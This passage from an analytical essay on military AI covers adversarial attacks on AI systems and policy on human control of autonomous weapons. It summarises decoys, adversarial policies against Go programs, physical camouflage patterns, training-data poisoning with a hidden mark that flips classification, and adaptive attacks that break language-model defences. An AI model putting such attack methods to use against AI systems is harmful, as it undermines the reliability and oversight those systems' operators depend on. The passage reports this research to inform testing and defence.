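SUBSAFE's narrow scope may therefore be its most useful lesson for AI. An army could update a drone's recognition software every month while keeping a small, separate program that decides where and for how long the drone may attack. That program could be simple enough to test fully and could change as rarely as a submarine's valves. Sullivan mentions that the Navy has brought electronic steering controls into SUBSAFE on its newer submarines, so the approach can work for some software. The separate program would not stop the drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank inside the permitted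 area.

The Navy also had time, because American submarines fought no naval war in those decades and one could stay in dock for another month without affecting a battle. By the 1990s the Navy was building about one submarine every two years, down from five a year. It had postponed the *Scorpion*'s inspections to meet demands for patrols and readiness, rather than because an enemy was sinking its ships. An army that is losing ground every week will find it much harder to hold back a drone with incomplete test records.

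## Experiments: opponents who search for a system's weaknesses

An enemy will look for whatever a drone's software gets wrong, even if the drone has complete test records, so the software's average accuracy in trials may be a poor predictor of its value in a war.

Suppose a detector classifies 98% of ordinary scenes correctly but always marks a certain plywood decoy as a tank. This hardly matters in peacetime, when objects of that shape are rare, but an enemy that discovers the weakness can build many of them. If the enemy has 100 tanks and builds 400 decoys, drones that attack everything the detector marks will target 98 tanks and 400 decoys, wasting about four attacks in five. The detector would still score 98% in a trial without decoys.

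### Eight Marines and a robot

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a trial from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing Squad X, a system meant to detect people approaching an infantry squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

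The Marines needed no access to the software. The system had learnt little more than what a walking person looks like, and more training data would probably have dealt with somersaults and boxes. Scharre said the trial did not show what AI could do by 2023, but he expects training data to leave out some cases and an enemy to look for them.

### Superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a much more capable system has fewer weaknesses of this kind. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, and trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but not the network's internal numbers.

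The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this method with a simple rule, but a new attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo does not detect that a large ring of its own stones is in danger. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

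The attackers played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo only because they had found positions that it misjudged. Human experts later learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the ring trick to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 92% of games, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
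- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. A new attacker still won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. Its win rate fell to 4% when the program examined eight times as many positions, but another attacker won 42% even against much deeper search.
- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

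Defending against a known attack took fairly little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. But no defence held against every new attacker, even in a game with fixed rules and few possible moves.

A result from a digital card game also suggests that strength in ordinary play is a poor measure of robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

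The Go attackers could practise as often as they liked against an exact copy of their target, and the copy never changed. An enemy army may lack these advantages, though it might get a copy by capturing an intact drone. Frequent software updates would make that copy less useful, so freezing a drone's software to keep its test results valid also helps the enemy.

### Disguises and decoys

Researchers have designed printed patterns that stop image-recognition programs from seeing an object. The RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, tested them in conditions closer to those of war. The team put patterns on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They knew everything about the three detection models they were targeting. When they added the patterns to the images digitally, detection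 fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. To work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft often watch, the patterns would have to be at least as big as football fields.

The RAND team also calculated that a disguise that worked in 99% of video frames would still reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. The calculation treats each frame as a separate attempt, but a pattern that fools a model in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the real gaps could be longer.

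Tests on cars support the RAND team's doubts. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published methods could hide road signs from four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle had no effect, although the other two worked every time. One likely reason is that the cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so a disguise has to work until the car has passed, while a fake sign only has to be detected once. A drone that stores its targets in memory would be harder to hide from but easier to fool with decoys.

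Disguises have continued to improve. In *AdvTiles* (2026), patterned clothing hid pedestrians from person detectors more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for a vehicle pattern, depending on the type of AI model, but the vehicle was a 1:18 scale replica.

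Armies used decoys long before AI. The Allies set up dummy tanks and landing craft in England before the Normandy landings in 1944, Yugoslav forces built mock tanks during NATO's bombing campaign in 1999, and Ukraine has made wooden copies of American rocket launchers. These were meant to deceive people as well as sensors, so they do not show whether AI is easier to fool. The RAND report leaves decoys to future work but points out that false alarms also take up the time of the people who check them. If an analyst needs two minutes per alarm, ruling out the 400 plywood tanks would take more than 13 hours.

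### Poisoned training data

An opponent can also slip doctored examples into a system's training data. For instance, someone might add photographs of tanks that bear a certain mark and label them "civilian lorry". The trained model could pass every ordinary test and still classify tanks with that mark as lorries.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that researchers have shown this to be practical for models that learn from large collections of web pages. Some defences can mathematically guarantee a limit on the damage, for example that 50 doctored images in a set of 100,000 cannot change a particular answer. Such a guarantee only helps if the army has some idea of how many images an enemy could insert.

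An enemy that can get into an army's computers may not need mathematically designed attacks on its AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than these attacks, which may fail in real conditions. Protecting the training data and the network that stores it may therefore matter as much as making the model robust.

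### What robustness costs

If brittle systems lose to opponents who study them, an army that wants to win has to make its systems robust. On this argument, safety and capability are inseparable for an army that faces an enemy, though making systems robust has drawbacks.

The usual defense is adversarial training. For each training image, engineers find the small change that most increases the model's error, and train the model on the changed image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for some tasks, a robust model has to be less accurate on unaltered inputs.

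In the paper's example, a program sorts objects into two classes using one strong clue that is right, say, 95% of the time and many faint clues that are each barely better than guessing. For a tank, the strong clue might be the gun barrel and the faint ones small details of colour and texture. Averaging the faint clues gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But an opponent who can shift every clue slightly can reverse all the faint ones at once, though not the strong one, and the average is then nearly always wrong.

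They show that a program with an ordinary error rate of δ can be right at most δ × p/(1 − p) of the time under attack. When p is 95%, this limit is 19δ. A program that is 99% accurate in ordinary conditions can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. A program that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

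More data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the clues themselves. But the example assumes that no program can be both very accurate and robust, which may not be true of real tanks. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples, though the effect was clearer for handwritten digits than for photographs. An army with only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle might therefore use adversarial training to make its program both more accurate and more robust.

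*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design on standard collections of photographs. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test, and only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

These figures give a rough estimate of when robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Suppose a robust model scores g percentage points lower than an ordinary model on ordinary images, and scores r% on attacked images, all of which the ordinary model gets wrong. The robust model is more accurate overall if the share of images under attack is above g/(g + r).

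| Test | Ordinary accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack | Share of images under attack above which the robust model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), small total change | 3.5 | 76% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 7.6 | 53% | 12% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), small change to every pixel | 8.5 | 47% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), small change to every pixel | 17.5 | 32% | 35% |

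An enemy who knew about the weakness could easily disguise more than 15% of its vehicles, so on most of these tests an army should accept the loss of accuracy. But the Jeep and the road signs suggest that an ordinary model would still recognise many disguised objects. If it recognised 40% of them, the threshold for ImageNet would rise from 15% to 56%. Robust training also covers only the kinds of change that engineers include, so a model that resists tiny changes to pixels may be no better at noticing a Marine in a cardboard box.

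Making a model robust may reduce its accuracy less as methods improve. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that they achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods by changing how training treats images that are hard for the model to classify. They tested their method on collections of small photographs and compared it mainly with other robust methods, so the result does not show that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

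Accepting a defence's drawbacks does not guarantee protection either. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers defeated ten proposed ways of detecting attacks, then seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, then all thirteen in a later group. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only input changes too small for a person to notice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. Many had seemed to work because their developers tested them against fixed attacks, but a real opponent would change its method after failing.

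### Repairing or replacing a brittle system

An army could use a more accurate but brittle model and repair it whenever the enemy finds a weakness, instead of making a model robust in advance. The RAND team compares this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which both sides kept defeating each other's equipment and gained from replacing it quickly. In one of the team's simulations, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar-image model's detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%.

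At the 12% threshold for CIFAR-10, if the enemy introduces a new disguise every 60 days and uses it on everything, the ordinary model is better only if the army notices and fixes the problem within about a week. The RAND team expects that writing a fix would take days to weeks and sending it out could take hours. How long it takes to notice the problem depends partly on luck and on how often people check the system's results. The US Navy took 21 months to isolate the faults in its torpedoes, even though no enemy was trying to hide them.

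An army might also accept brittle drones because they are cheap and it can send more of them. Sending more works well if the drones fail independently. If each of three drones has a 40% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is about 6%. But if a decoy fools the software they share, they all fail, and sending more won't help. Using different software or sensors on some drones would reduce this risk, but it would make them harder to maintain.

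Competition with an enemy therefore gives an army a strong reason to fix weaknesses that make it lose battles, but robust training is only one way to do so. The enemy has much less reason to expose a detector that mistakes tractors for tanks, unless it can use the resulting civilian deaths as propaganda. Some repairs could make that mistake more common. For example, a detector retrained to spot half-hidden tanks may also mark more half-hidden tractors as tanks. Other repairs, such as retraining the detector to ignore plywood decoys, may make it safer for everyone.

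### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these weaknesses. When it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), DARPA (2019) said it wanted a new generation of defences because existing ones protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. In 2021 the programme released several public tools, including Armory, which lets researchers test defences repeatedly against known attacks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD (DARPA, 2021). GARD also used a public collection of real-world examples of printed patterns that can fool image recognition (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

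DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that by March 2024 DARPA had handed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The tools make it easier to compare defences and catch old mistakes. But the Go experiments showed that passing a test against known attacks is weak evidence of safety against a new one.

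The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out how much these attacks matter in the field. DARPA said in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and the access. Its programme page, *SABER*, says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown.

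Laboratory results overstate the danger when an attack depends on a close, clear view or on full knowledge of the model. They can also understate it, because researchers often limit themselves to small changes in an image, while a real enemy can use a cardboard box or combine decoys with smoke, darkness and jamming.

Under its SABER programme, DARPA plans to build a team of specialists who test military AI systems by attacking them. The team will work on self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras, so the team will have to consider several sensors at once. DARPA plans to give the attackers different amounts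 of information about the systems, which could show how much an enemy would gain from capturing one. It has published the programme's aims and rules, but there seem to be no public test results yet.

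## What the United States, NATO and China have promised

Militaries have to decide how much testing a drone needs before troops get it, and who may skip the tests in an emergency. The United States, NATO and China have all published rules or principles on military AI. The texts use many of the same words, but a weapon that counts as controllable under one might not under another.

### The American principles of 2020

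In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, which say that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover office software as well as weapons.

To count as "reliable" here, an AI system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service. The principle doesn't require a minimum level of performance, so a drone that hits 30 targets per 100 flights could satisfy it as well as one that hits 60, if the department had tested both. But it gives commanders a reason not to send a drone into fog if the drone's defined use is in clear weather.

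"Governable" means that a system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if it behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that drafted the principles, had proposed that either a person or an automatic mechanism could switch the system off. The adopted version leaves out this detail. Only an automatic mechanism could switch off a drone whose radio link is jammed.

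### Directive 3000.09

The principles are broad, but Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials should review a particular weapon. Under the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), three senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that the tests covered what an enemy might do, that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that the legal review is complete.

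The directive also requires engineers to retest a weapon's software whenever they change it after the main operational trial, to make sure that the critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, they must test that state as well. The submarine programme has a similar rule about reopened systems.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, but if one on an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link, it must not pick new targets by itself. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they don't select people as targets. Patriot's automatic mode fits that description fairly well, so the exemption covers the sort of automation involved in the 2003 accidents. Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary tests.

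The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person might assess the area and decide to launch a weapon that then works by itself. The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, so commanders could claim to have met the standard whether they release a drone over open sea or over a town.

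The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, except for its legal part, when there is an urgent military need. On a close reading of the 2012 text, testing is still required under a waiver because that duty is in a different part of the directive, but the officials who would have checked that the tests were good enough are no longer involved. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the department has had to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver, explaining why it was granted and how long it is expected to last. Congress can't block the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that the provision doesn't require the department to update Congress if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

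The waiver is sensible if officials judge urgency well, but the Deputy Secretary would have to decide before anyone had properly measured the risk of failure.

The 2023 revision kept most of this. It changed some of the reviewers and required AI in weapons to follow the 2020 principles. It also exempted supervised systems from senior review if they protect drones from attack by other equipment, so an army could use more automation without that review as it fielded more drones.

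### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. NSPM-11's criticism that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" supports that interpretation, but the memorandum also requires all AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

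These four terms differ from the 2020 principles in ways that matter for testing. In 2020 "reliable" described mainly what the department would do, while in NSPM-11 it describes how the system performs. Unlike the 2020 wording, the memorandum also includes robustness outside the conditions a system was built for, but it sets no minimum. A drone that hits 60 targets per 100 flights in sunshine and five in fog would still meet the definition, which requires only "a level of performance".

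Unlike the 2020 principle, the definition of controllability doesn't mention an off switch, though it could cover one. Steerability concerns a system's "internal behavior", so checking it thoroughly might mean looking inside an AI model as well as watching what it does.

The White House told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities. It set no budget or deadline, and the research depends on Congress providing money. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks, and to revise their buying procedures to bring in the most advanced commercial models quickly. The memorandum also called for a plan for more computing power, which should include a test range for AI.

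Congress had already ordered some of the same work on a slower timetable. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2026 act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful model used by 50 targeting officers might not qualify. New models could be in use for well over a year before the first assessments are due.

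The memorandum's most distinctive requirement is that no company or adversary should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not make important changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

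This demand makes military sense because an army can't rely on software that its supplier may switch off during a battle. The approval rule also helps with testing, since it stops a company from replacing the tested version with an untested one. But if a company discovered that its model had begun to label ambulances as military lorries, it could warn the government and offer a repair, but not shut the model down itself. Civilians in those ambulances would remain at risk until officials acted.

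The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. These exceptions concern which companies the government deals with. The memorandum has no separate procedure for waiving the four qualities.

The White House and the privacy group EPIC disagree about how much the memorandum's safety language matters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents fast adoption and assurance as parts of one plan to give troops advanced and reliable AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". EPIC is mainly concerned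 with surveillance and government data, so its criticism has little bearing on whether weapons will work.

### The missing update and the Senate's provisions

NSPM-11 also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Department of Defense does not seem to have published one. A fiscal 2024 law requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, so the defence committees may learn of a new version before the public does.

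On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which would write much of the existing policy into law (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Under the draft, human judgment would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The department would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, much as Naval Reactors does with blown fuses.

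Some of this came from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions, although these largely follow a bill by two Democrats. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require a new policy within a year, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate text does not specify what would happen to the directive's waiver, so if it became law, it might be unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still skip the review.

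The bill then stalled in the Senate. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a motion to open debate failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, when it needed 60 votes. The vote record does not give the reasons. By 15 October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not got past committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong safeguards in the final bill. At that point the Senate's rules for autonomous weapons were a proposal that negotiators could weaken or drop.

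### NATO

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its definitions of reliability and governability closely follow the American ones, including the well-defined uses and the ability to switch a system off. NATO added that testing could use its own certification procedures or those of its members.

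NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 kept the principles and gave more attention to generative AI and testing. It called for an alliance-wide network of test facilities and methods. A board of national representatives, set up in 2022, works on standards for responsible use, but each government decides whether its systems comply, and NATO can't stop a member from fielding a weapon.

Allies have a strong practical reason to want common standards, because they may suffer from each other's failures. After a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, Britain could repair its own identification equipment, but it had to rely on the United States to fix Patriot. If allies agree on tests, each gets some protection from faults in the others' systems.

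### China

China published its position paper on military AI in December 2021. In it, China asks all governments to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to keep weapons under human control, and to ensure that people can stop them at any time. China also says that people must bear the final responsibility, and that major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. The paper does not describe any Chinese procedure for testing or approving a weapon.

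In other papers, submitted to United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, China describes an unacceptable autonomous weapon as having five features. It is lethal, works without human control throughout its mission, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target or situation, and can learn to expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

China gives up very little by opposing weapons that meet its five-part definition, because hardly any real weapon does. The Israeli Harpy doesn't meet it, because it attacks radars rather than killing regardless of target. A drone that finds and attacks people by itself doesn't meet it either if it obeys a recall order. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, because it would be as dangerous to their own troops as to the enemy.

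The 2022 paper's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this excludes a drone that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link, but the drone is not clearly unacceptable either if it attacks only certain targets. Many weapons that armies now want fall between China's two categories. The United States has not settled the question either, and Just Security argued in July 2026 that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

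Chinese officers and engineers also discuss control in writing meant mainly for each other. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The experts he read thought China faced serious technical obstacles, including poor data, vulnerable networks and doubts about whether troops could trust AI. Their articles are better evidence of military demand than the diplomatic papers, because the experts are admitting weaknesses to colleagues. But they do not decide what the army buys, and some may describe problems to win research money.

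### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments said that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two leaders had said this together. They set up no inspections, and neither government explained in its account what human control would involve.

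The United States had gone further in a 2022 policy review, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The difference matters if, for example, a warning program wrongly reports 50 incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a retaliatory strike. This would satisfy the Lima wording because a person made the decision, even though the program's mistake caused the war. People who approve a computer's recommendation under pressure do not always catch its mistakes, as the Patriot crews found. In September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting, China declined to endorse an international declaration with wording similar to the American review's, though it may have objected to other parts of the declaration.

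The Senate draft is closer to the narrow version. It would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, although the memorandum called for a classified annex.

### Who checks, and who can waive

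| Text | What it requires | Who checks | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US principles (2020) | Tests within defined uses; a way to switch AI off | The Department of Defense itself | No waiver procedure; the department can change them |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Human judgment; realistic tests; approval before development and before fielding | Three senior officials at each stage | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, except its legal part, for urgent need |
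| NSPM-11 (2026) | AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable; no outside power to disable it | Agency heads; White House advisers review the test methods | Agency heads can exempt a company for up to a year; the president can change the memorandum |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 (not law as of October 2026) | Supervision, a way to end attacks, target records, incident reports; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | The Pentagon's operational test office and senior reviewers | Unclear, because it doesn't address the directive's waiver |
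| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | Tests within defined uses; a way to switch AI off; compliance with law | Each member, with advice from a NATO board | No waiver procedure; members decide how to comply |
| Chinese position paper (2021) | Human control; people able to stop weapons at any time | No checking body named | No waiver procedure; the paper is not binding |
| US and Chinese nuclear statements (2024) | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Either government can abandon its statement |

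None of these texts gives an outsider the power to stop a weapon, though a parliament or court may still intervene under other laws. The Senate draft would make the American rules harder for a defence secretary to change.

### Four kinds of control

Engineers usually use "controllable" to mean under technical control. NSPM-11's definition has this meaning, and so does the requirement for an off switch in the American and NATO principles.

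Control can also mean the authority to give orders. NSPM-11 repeatedly mentions the chain of command, and its rule against outside disabling concerns this kind of control. A drone with a reliable off switch would still break the rule if the manufacturer could operate the switch. Chinese officials have a similar concern when they call technology "independent and controllable", a common phrase for equipment that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

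In China, control has a political meaning too. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with commanders. An autonomous weapon could worry the Party even if it always hit the right target. That may make Chinese leaders more cautious about autonomy, but a leader who doubted his officers' loyalty might prefer a machine that carried out headquarters' orders exactly. Neither motive would make the weapon better at identifying targets.

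The fourth meaning is protection against hijacking. In the 2012 directive, "loss of control" means loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who breaks into the software. That wording does not clearly cover an advanced AI system that nobody could correct. Congress came closer to addressing such systems in the fiscal 2026 act, which orders a committee of senior Pentagon officials to report by 31 January 2027 on how to govern AI that approaches or matches human abilities across most tasks. The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own.

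### Need, reputation or permission

These documents don't show whether a tester ever delayed a weapon, or whether a commander who needed drones quickly got them anyway.

The more detailed rules probably reflect real military need. An official who only wanted good publicity would have little reason to specify software retests or what a weapon should do after losing its radio link. The rule against outsiders disabling weapons may also drive away suppliers with useful technology, and governments seem willing to take that risk to keep control over their own weapons.

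Other parts make more sense as attempts to protect a reputation. The 2020 principles came two years after Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and the Pentagon wanted technology companies to keep working with it. China's definition lets it support a ban at the United Nations without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

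Rules can also work as permission. Directive 3000.09 sets out how the services can get autonomous weapons approved, though many people had expected it to forbid them. A programme manager who has three senior signatures can field such a weapon with much less fear of blame. This process can still improve safety, because a manager may have to fix a drone's target recognition to get the signatures.

Budget plans can also conflict with written requirements. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

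## Acquisition records: what is tested before use

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, partly because M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam. The office's budget, staff and list of programmes show how much independent testing the United States pays for, and all three shrank in 2025.

### How operational testing works

A new weapon usually goes through two kinds of trial. First, engineers check that it meets its technical specifications. Then, in operational testing, troops use it in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a Washington watchdog group, explains that operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in a fight. A drone could have the promised speed and range and still fail because cold, tired soldiers take ten minutes to launch it.

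The Army, Navy and Air Force run most of these tests themselves. The test office oversees the tests of every programme above certain cost thresholds, as the law requires, and of any others it adds to its list. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a programme's managers can't easily hide a bad result. The Navy had no such official when the Bureau of Ordnance was defending the Mark 14 torpedo. Particle.news' *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s weapons-testing watchdog* reports that the office has documented reliability problems in the F-35 and challenged an Army claim that a hypersonic weapon was ready.

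### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45. In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

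The cut was larger than the staff numbers show, because contractors did much of the office's analysis. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that Hegseth also removed most contract staff, between 100 and 200 people. Counting them, the office lost roughly 77% to 85% of its workforce. Many of the contractors worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the institute received a notice ending all its work for the office.

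The department later restored some posts. The figures below come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
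| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained about a quarter of the civilian posts it lost, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare had regained one of the 15 it lost. Estimates of the starting point differ. A letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites 126 posts from the same audit.

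The office also cut its list of programmes from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cuts, nearly six just after them, and four by January. GAO found several reasons for the shorter list, so the loss of staff may explain only part of it. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 programmes dropped, including the Army's new rifle, although the office was created partly because of problems with an earlier rifle.

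The test office sees even less of the fastest programmes. The Pentagon can field new equipment quickly through a route called the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use the fast route to avoid operational tests.

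The committee members' letter quotes GAO as concluding that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff told the auditors that they had been given programmes outside their expertise and had lost access to the institute's test data for about two months. The members also wrote that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

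The letter comes from Hegseth's critics, and neither it nor the audit identifies a weapon that failed because of the cuts. One year is a short time for such a failure to appear, and the services still run their own tests. But much of the damage in the Mark 14 and M16 cases came from letting an office judge its own product, and the United States now relies more on that kind of testing.

### The January 2026 strategy

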